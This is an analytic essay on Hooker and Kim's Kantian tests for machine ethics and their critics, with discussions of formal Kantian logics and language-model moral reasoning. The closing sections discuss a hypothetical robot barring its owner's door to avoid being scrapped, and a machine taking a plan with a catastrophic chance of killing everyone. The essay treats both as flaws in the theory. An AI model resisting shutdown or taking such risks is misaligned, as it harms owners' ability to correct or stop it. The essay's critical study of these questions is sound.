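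If the pedestrian has a 1 percent chance of leaping clear, not braking also passes the autonomy test. The utility test then decides, and it requires the driver to keep going. This one-point change in the pedestrian's chances reverses the verdict, although a ninety-point change in the passengers' chances did not affect it. Real pedestrians nearly always have some chance of escape, so the example depends on stipulating that this one has none.

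The same gap would let someone point a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pull the trigger. The utility test would normally forbid this, but a separate autonomy test is supposed to protect people even when harming them would benefit others. A limit on the probability of interference would help, but Hooker and Kim offer no way to derive one, and a limit of zero would forbid driving.

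The joint principle causes the opposite problem for a fleet of self-driving cars. Kim and colleagues treat the software's designer as the agent, and the designer's rule applies to every car. If braking in this situation causes a crash nine times in ten, the designer must believe that a braking rule will eventually injure people in the cars behind. The rule therefore fails for the same reason as the bomb in the crowd. A rule against braking also fails, because it will injure pedestrians, so the designer has no permissible rule. Hooker's idea of implied consent might make the braking rule permissible, since most drivers would themselves brake for a pedestrian, but it is less clear that they would do so at a 90 percent risk of killing eight people.

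### Utility among the permitted acts

Utilitarians usually judge an act by its consequences. Kim and colleagues instead ask what the agent could rationally believe about them, so a doctor who prescribes the drug with the best evidence behind it does nothing wrong if the patient unexpectedly reacts badly. In symbols, their test is:

◇∀B(E(C(a), B(a)) → u(C(a), A(a)) ≥ u(C(a), B(a)))

Here u is the total net expected utility of an act for everyone affected, → means "if … then", and B stands for any alternative act. E means that the alternative is available, generalizable and respectful of autonomy. The agent must be able to believe that no such alternative would produce more utility. Because of E, an agent never has to justify rejecting a murder that would produce more utility.

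Their example is a driver who wants to join a busy main road from a side street and can either wait for a gap or push in. In some countries, other drivers expect people to push in and make allowances for it. Elsewhere, they consider it wrong and do not expect it, so pushing in could cause an accident, and waiting has the higher expected utility. Kim and colleagues would collect popular views about acceptable driving to find out which kind of place it is. These views are evidence about what would happen and do not settle what is right. Observing how drivers react would be better evidence, since people may disapprove of pushing in and still brake for it.

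Kim and colleagues say utility is whatever the agent is rationally committed to valuing as an end in itself, such as happiness. An agent committed to knowledge instead would get different duties from the same formula. McDonald complains that they never explain what utility is or how a machine would measure it. They do explain what it is in these general terms, but they give no unit for measuring happiness or knowledge.

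Kim and colleagues add up people's utilities as a convenient approximation. They concede in a footnote that one might instead maximize the utility of the worst-off person, or combine total utility with fairness. If one plan gives two people 10 units and 0, and another gives them 4 each, the first plan has the higher total but the second is better for the worst-off person. Hooker's draft also leaves open how sentient a creature must be for its utility to count, and notes that piercing a worm with a fishhook may differ ethically from doing the same to a chimpanzee.

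B ranges over everything the driver could do, including turning round to help at a food bank, so the test is harder to apply than the two-option merging example suggests. McDonald imagines asking a self-driving car for a trip to buy brie and being told that other activities would benefit society more. The objection holds against the formula as written. A designer could restrict the list of alternatives, but that choice would then largely determine the answer.

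### Which plans deserve protection?

Autonomy protects only ethical plans, so the test requires a way to identify them. Kim and colleagues count a plan as unethical for this purpose if it violates the generalization or utility principle, or interferes with a plan that violates neither, "and so on recursively". This works for self-defence. A person walking home interferes with nobody, so a mugger who attacks them has an unethical plan, and fighting back does not violate the mugger's autonomy.

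But the chain does not always end. McDonald imagines two guests at a party who both want the last slice of brie. Suppose both plans pass the other two tests. If the first guest's plan is ethical, the second guest's plan is unethical because it interferes with the first. That leaves the first guest free to take the slice. Starting with the second guest gives the reverse. Both answers are consistent, so the definition does not determine which plan is ethical. If three plans form a ring, each interfering only with the next, no answer is consistent. If the first is ethical, the second is not, so the third is, so the first is not.

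The utility test adds another circularity. To find out whether a plan maximizes utility, one must know which alternatives respect autonomy. Whether an alternative respects autonomy depends on whether the plans it interferes with are ethical, and so partly on whether those plans maximize utility. A programmer would need a rule for where to start.

### McDonald's counterexamples

McDonald's own argument from the brie example is simpler. The guest who gets there first does nothing wrong, so the autonomy principle is too strict. Neither Hooker nor Kim appears to have replied to McDonald in print, although Hooker returned to machine ethics in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a position paper in the workshop proceedings *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (Nerode and Liu 2024). Any defence of the principle therefore has to rely mainly on the earlier papers.

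Part of the defence is that McDonald misstates the principle by requiring consistency with any other agent's plans and leaving out both consent and the limit to ethical plans. McDonald also reads the second half of the 2021 formula as allowing an act whenever the two agents' reasons differ, but it requires that the reasons cannot both hold. A mugger's reasons differ from the victim's, but both can hold at once, so the mugging still fails the test.

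These corrections do not resolve the brie example. Hooker and Kim could say that plans are conditional, so the second guest plans to take the slice if it is still there, and that condition is false after the first guest eats it. But the formula's comparison of the reasons leaves out the first guest's act. The slice could be there when the first guest arrives and, if left alone, still be there a minute later. Both guests' reasons can therefore hold together, but they cannot both eat the slice, so taking it counts as a violation.

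Including the first guest's act in the comparison would fix this case, but the test would then miss real conflicts. Someone walking home plans to do so if they can still walk, and an attacker who breaks their leg makes that condition false, so the test would find no conflict there either. The cases differ because the victim has a claim to the leg, while neither guest had a claim to the slice. Neither formula has a term for who is entitled to what, so McDonald's objection still applies.

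McDonald next supposes that someone plans to be sold into slavery. Hooker and Kim can exclude many such cases, because a starving person who sells themselves has no realistic alternative, and the AI Magazine article accepts consent only if giving it is a coherent action plan. The remaining cases involve well-informed people who have other options. The 2018 formula covers only conflicts with other agents' plans, so it cannot rule out what people do to themselves. The utility test usually would rule out selling oneself, because slavery is so miserable. Whether the cases that pass this test are wrong is disputed, and McDonald mostly appeals to the intuition that they are.

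In **Lock**, a buyer agrees that a self-driving car will keep its doors locked unless the driver is doing whatever most benefits the greatest number of people. McDonald says that this passes all three tests but violates the trapped driver's autonomy. It is doubtful that it passes the utility test, since a contract that aims at the greatest benefit may not produce it, and locked cars would be dangerous and frightening. The buyer's consent would also be invalid if every car came with the same terms. But if the buyer understood the contract and could have bought another car, the case raises the same problem as the patient's after six months, because Hooker and Kim do not say whether consent binds someone who has changed their mind.

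Veer is a hypothetical society where everyone owns a self-driving car and agrees that, when a crash seems inevitable, a car may veer towards pedestrians if there are fewer of them than people in the car. The policy would fail the autonomy test in any real society, because children cannot give informed consent and some adults would refuse. If everyone did consent and had realistic alternatives, Hooker and Kim's tests would probably allow the policy. Allowing it is not obviously a mistake, since it might improve everyone's chances of survival.

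McDonald thinks Kant's Formula of Humanity would forbid all these arrangements because they treat people merely as means. That reason fits Veer poorly. The passengers would be just as safe if the pavement were empty, so the car harms the pedestrian without using the pedestrian as a means.

The demand is stronger when someone has no plans to protect. Hooker and Kim say that interfering with a person's behaviour violates no autonomy if the person "simply has not formulated a clear rationale". A nursing-home resident with dementia, for example, might often wander towards the garden without being able to say why. By this standard, staff who lock her door for their own convenience do not violate her autonomy. Locking it might still fail the utility test, but that test weighs her distress against their convenience, which is the kind of trade-off the autonomy test exists to prevent. Kant's formula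 would protect her if she counts as a person in his sense, but McDonald notes that philosophers disagree about who does.

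## From logical tests to a working machine

In their 2018 paper, Hooker and Kim leave most of the work of applying the tests to the programmer, whom they treat as the agent. The programmer has to find the maximal action plan behind each rule, gather the facts and decide what it would be rational to believe about them.

As a step towards automation, Hooker and Kim propose an "ethical blocks world". The name recalls the simulated tables of toy blocks on which early AI researchers tested planning programs. In the ethical version, every agent would have precisely defined action plans, so a computer could assess the plans by calculation alone.

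Such a world is easy to sketch, though Kim and colleagues did not present one in their 2021 paper. In an imaginary town, each ambulance makes ten trips a day, two of them for emergencies. Drivers give way as long as at least half of all sirens are for real emergencies. If every ambulance used its siren on all ten trips, only a fifth of sirens would be for real emergencies, so drivers would stop giving way and the siren would no longer save time. The plan to use the siren whenever it is faster therefore fails the generalization test. If drivers gave way as long as at least one siren in ten was for a real emergency, the plan would pass. The calculation is simple, but the verdict depends on when drivers give way, which someone would have to find out in a real town.

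### Hybrid value alignment

Kim and colleagues propose a hybrid approach to value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. The approach is hybrid because it uses ethics and observation for separate tasks. A rule base supplies the action plans. For each plan, each ethical principle yields a test proposition, a statement that must be true for the plan to pass. Surveys or machine learning then provide evidence about whether it is true.

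Suppose an ambulance's software contains the rule C(a) ⇒ A(a), where:

- C(a): an ambulance under a's control can reach its destination sooner by using siren and lights.
- A(a): a will direct the ambulance to use siren and lights.

Putting these into the generalization formula gives the test proposition ◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a)). This means that the designer can rationally believe that sirens would still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip. Researchers could ask drivers whether they would keep giving way. If most would not, the test proposition is probably false, and the designer must drop the rule or add a condition, such as a medical emergency. A revised rule then needs its own test propositions, including those for autonomy and utility.

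Substituting a plan into a formula is mechanical, so Kim and colleagues think software could generate the propositions for each test, though less easily for the utility test. Finding out whether those propositions are true is harder.

Others had already proposed combining principles with learning. Wendell Wallach, Colin Allen and Iva Smit recommended a hybrid approach in 2008, and in 2017 Thomas Arnold and colleagues suggested using explicit rules to constrain what a machine learns from watching people. Kim and colleagues largely agree with Arnold's group but ask what the machine would still be learning within those constraints. If it were learning ethical norms, the norms would still come from what people happen to do, so Kim and colleagues let the machine learn only facts.

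### The gap between "is" and "ought"

The motive for this restriction is the old philosophical point that factual premises alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the mistake with the argument that because few people tell the truth, not telling the truth is ethical. They call alignment "mimetic" if the machine imitates human behaviour or opinion, and "anchored" if its behaviour is tied to values that matter in themselves, such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would be honest apart from recognised exceptions.

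Their main example of mimetic alignment is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. It began repeating their racist and misogynistic remarks, and Microsoft shut it down. In a more successful example, a robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by observing pedestrians, but only because its designers chose well-behaved pedestrians. Kim and colleagues suggest that it might have become a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded New York street. They are also wary of settling moral questions by vote, and recall that Pennsylvania legislators voted 77 to 45 in 1838 to deny Black men the vote.

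The hybrid scheme still uses public opinion as evidence. In the case of a driver who pushes into a stream of traffic, the 2018 paper uses local opinion for all three tests. Where people accept pushing in, the plan is generalizable because everyone already does it and traffic still flows. Other drivers may have implicitly consented to it, and people's preferences are a rough guide to utility.

The gap between "is" and "ought" means that a moral conclusion needs a moral premise, but it doesn't determine which one. To conclude that a thief ought not to steal because his reasons would no longer apply if everyone acted on them, Kim and colleagues must assume that people ought not to act on such reasons. They state this premise openly, but someone else could just as openly start from the premise that machines ought to have our values. Kim and colleagues reply that this rival premise defeats itself,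 because people do not want to have all the values they observe in others. That is a good reply to anyone who would have machines copy behaviour, but a weaker one to anyone who would have them learn what people approve of on reflection.

The test propositions have the same gap. Each begins with ◇, so it concerns what an agent can rationally believe, whereas a survey measures what people do believe. Kim and colleagues conceded in 2018 that common opinion can be irrational and offered it only as a first approximation. Someone still has to judge when the evidence is good enough, which means applying a norm, though one about belief rather than morals. McDonald similarly doubts that facts and values separate as cleanly as the scheme requires, citing the concept of a person as an example.

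### Why the machine needs rules

Kim and colleagues conclude that the part of a machine that makes ethically relevant decisions must be rule-based, since their tests apply only to action plans. In 2021 they cited a report that many self-driving car companies were returning to hand-written rules, and noted that an ordinary car contains more than 100,000 lines of code. The most capable AI systems are now large neural networks, which contain no list of rules to inspect.

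Kim and colleagues also argued that moral thought is systematic and networks are not. Anyone who can think that it is wrong for Jane to lie to Mary can also think that it is wrong for Mary to lie to Jane. Networks that relied only on associations struggled with such swaps, but language models now handle them easily, so this argument for rules is much weaker. The better argument for rules is that people can read and test them.

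One suggestion is to extract rules that approximate a network's behaviour and test those instead. But a rule can match the network's usual behaviour without being the reason for it, so the problem of identifying the real action plan remains. In their AI Magazine article, Hooker and Kim consider testing the plan "if the network recommends the siren, use it". The designer would then have to work out what would happen if every ambulance followed the network's recommendations, which is hard when nobody knows what the network is responding to.

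Even with a rule base, a computer could not run the tests as written, because the papers give no rules of proof for the notation. Suppose everyone has a certain plan and its reasons apply to Bob. A human reader infers that Bob will act on the plan, but a theorem prover needs a rule that permits the inference.

### Two Kantian logics

Other researchers have supplied rules of proof for Kant's Formula of Universal Law. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) implemented the formula in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs and helps find them, by adding about 100 lines of code to an existing logic of obligation. In this system, a maxim consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. A maxim is effective when its goal comes about if and only if the agent adopts the maxim. The system prohibits any maxim that would stop being effective if everyone adopted it.

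When Singh put the theory into a computer, the formula led to a contradiction for empty maxims such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast", a flaw that a reader could easily miss. Singh excluded these maxims, and an automated search then confirmed that the remaining system was consistent.

Singh also wrote eight tests of whether a formalization fits Kantian ethics. They include whether its obligations ever contradict each other and whether it can prohibit killing. Singh's version passed all eight, the original logic passed none, and a version based on Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two. Singh drew the tests partly from moral intuition and checked the new version against them while writing it, which makes these results weaker evidence.

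The system prohibits lying but permits joking. Singh assumes that if everyone uttered a given falsehood, nobody would believe it. A lie would then fail, because its goal requires belief, but a joke would not. The system also permits lying to a murderer who asks where a victim is hiding. Singh follows Christine Korsgaard, who argued that a murderer who conceals his purpose is himself a liar, so the relevant maxim is about lying to liars. But according to a comment in Singh's code, the proof does not use the assumptions taken from Korsgaard, since they are too weak to prohibit the lie, so it does not reconstruct her argument. Her argument also would not cover the people hiding Anne Frank if the police made no secret of what they wanted. Korsgaard thought the right response to an honest murderer was to refuse to answer.

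Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, offers a quantified modal logic with explicit rules for willing, causing and acting for a purpose. A maxim is permissible if an agent can will both the maxim and its universal version without contradiction. Olson proves by hand that three maxims are impermissible, with the help of some background facts:

| Maxim | Main background facts | Contradiction |
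|---|---|---|
| Make a false promise to get travel money | A promise brings in money only if someone believes it, and people believe promises only if nobody makes false ones | The promise both does and does not bring in the money |
| Murder a rival candidate to get a job securely | Another candidate wants the same job, and murder secures it only if nobody murders the murderer | The murder both does and does not secure the job |
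| Never help anyone, to have more leisure | Everyone wants leisure, and nobody can live without some help | The agent both is and is not alive |

The last proof rules out a plan that passes Hooker and Kim's generalization test. But Olson then derives a duty to help someone *in order to have leisure*, because the definition of obligation keeps the purpose of the original maxim. That is an odd result for a logic designed for judging purposes as well as acts.

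The background facts are also too strong. People do make false promises, and others still believe promises. Olson recognises this and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most".

A more serious problem is that the logic has no way to represent time. One of its rules is that if p implies q, anyone who wills p also wills q. Suppose Karli has no travel money and wills to have some. Then "if Karli has travel money, she has none" counts as true, because its second half is true. By the rule, she wills both to have the money and not to have it, which another rule forbids. As written, the logic would therefore forbid any plan to bring about something not already the case. Olson could probably repair this by dating the statements or limiting which facts carry over into the imagined world.

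Both systems would still prohibit some harmless plans, such as the visit to the quiet museum. They also depend on someone describing the maxim well. Singh discusses the maxim "when I am a man, I will marry a man", which critics say fails because universal adoption would end sexual reproduction. Kantians answer that the real maxim is to marry the person one loves. Olson notes that a murder described as destroying a collection of cells might pass, and grants that choosing the right description may still require moral intuition. Hooker and Kim's approach may require it too, though neither author cites them.

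### Can language models apply the tests?

In 2022, McDonald doubted that machines could apply Hooker and Kim's tests. A machine would need some conception of belief and rationality to judge what is rational to believe, and it would have to understand psychology to identify an agent's reasons. It would also have to imagine a world in which everyone acted on the same plan, which McDonald thought went far beyond the pattern recognition of neural networks. McDonald left open whether future systems might be able to apply the tests.

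Language models largely address the point about imagination. When asked what would happen if every ambulance used its siren on every trip, a current model can explain that drivers would learn to ignore sirens. It can also suggest the general plan behind a narrow rule. But such answers may not be reliable enough to decide what a machine is allowed to do.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave a range of language models 640 dilemmas about which of two groups of people a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. Another model sorted their reasons into 16 types, half about consequences and half about duties. Models that reasoned before choosing relied more on duties, while those that chose first and then explained relied more on consequences. More capable models relied more on consequences when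 the groups differed in size, and more on duties when the groups were equal.

None of the 16 types involves asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, so the study does not test Hooker and Kim's principles directly. But it casts doubt on finding a model's maximal action plan by asking for it. The models may have acted on different reasons when they chose before explaining, or they may have made up reasons afterwards, and their explanations alone cannot show which.

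This matters less if a designer uses the language model only to supply facts, as the hybrid scheme intends. But because the model learns largely from what people have written, its prediction of how drivers would react is a little like the result of a very large survey. The designer still has to judge whether that prediction is rational to believe.

### Would a truly autonomous machine be ethical?

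In 2019, Hooker and Kim shifted their focus from designers to machines that might form their own action plans. AI researchers usually define autonomy as independence from human control, and Hooker and Kim agree that a merely independent machine could be dangerous. For example, a robot told to make dinner might put the cat in the microwave. They argue that true autonomy means acting on coherent reasons and that ethical principles are conditions of coherence, so a truly autonomous act cannot be unethical.

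The argument does not rule out a robot that microwaves the cat; it implies only that such a robot would not be truly autonomous. To prevent such behavior, engineers would need a machine that could give its reasons, imagine everyone acting on them and judge what it was rational to believe about the result. Hooker and Kim call this "an extremely daunting challenge" and say their article offers a better concept of autonomy, not an engineering solution.

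Hooker's 2018 draft gives the example of a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. Its owner asks why, and the robot answers that its joints are rusting and a mechanic told it to avoid water. Hooker thinks that an owner who can routinely explain the robot's behaviour by reasons like these may regard it as an agent. An owner who chooses to treat it as one then owes it certain duties, including not lying to it for convenience, not locking it in a closet during a holiday if it behaves, and not throwing it away when a better model comes out. Hooker doubts that people have any duty to promote the happiness of machines.

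The owner may still stop the robot from misbehaving, but the interference must be minimal. If the robot does nothing but wreck furniture while the owner is away, the owner may lock it up. If it wrecks furniture between chores, the owner should install a fix that stops only the wrecking. The owner may switch the robot off for repairs if it consents, and Hooker expects a fully autonomous robot to consent because it could not otherwise carry out its duties. Hooker admits that this could lead to a growing number of obsolete machines that nobody may discard. The published article omits the household robot and the duties owed to it.

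A Kantian might deny that the robot is an agent. McDonald notes that Kant considers persons special because they can govern themselves by moral rules. Hooker's robot, however, pursues goals that its makers chose. Hooker replies that people get their goals from nature and society in much the same way. That is fair, though people sometimes reject the goals they were brought up with.

Hooker and Kim's own theory creates a harder problem. In a footnote to the published article, they classify the output of a robot's neural network as a cause of its behaviour rather than a reason for it. A robot could talk sensibly about rust as its reason for not washing the dishes even if rust had nothing to do with it, and its owner could not tell from conversation alone whether the explanation was true.

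In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) cites Hooker and Kim's work as an example of research on giving AI deontological constraints, but argues that an AI that follows moral rules may still be dangerous. D'Alessandro calls an AI morally aligned if plausible moral rules guide its behaviour, and safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger people. An AI can be one without the other, and standard forms of deontology do not guarantee safety. When catastrophe is possible, D'Alessandro would put safety first, partly because extinction is irreversible and people cannot be sure that an AI has the right principles and applies them correctly.

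Hooker predicts in his draft that autonomous machines would not take over, because oppressing people violates their autonomy. But the autonomy test has the same gap here as in the revolver case. A plan with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and a 90 percent chance of bringing enormous benefits passes the test because it might harm nobody. If the plan is also generalizable and the benefits are large enough, the utility test requires the machine to carry it out.

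The duties owed to machines add another danger. If it is unethical to scrap a well-behaved robot, a robot that bars the door to stop its owner from scrapping it prevents only unethical behaviour, so by Hooker's principle of interference it violates nobody's autonomy. Hooker lets owners restrain a robot that misbehaves, but an owner may suspect a serious fault without being able to prove it. D'Alessandro's argument implies that the owner should be free to switch the robot off in that case.
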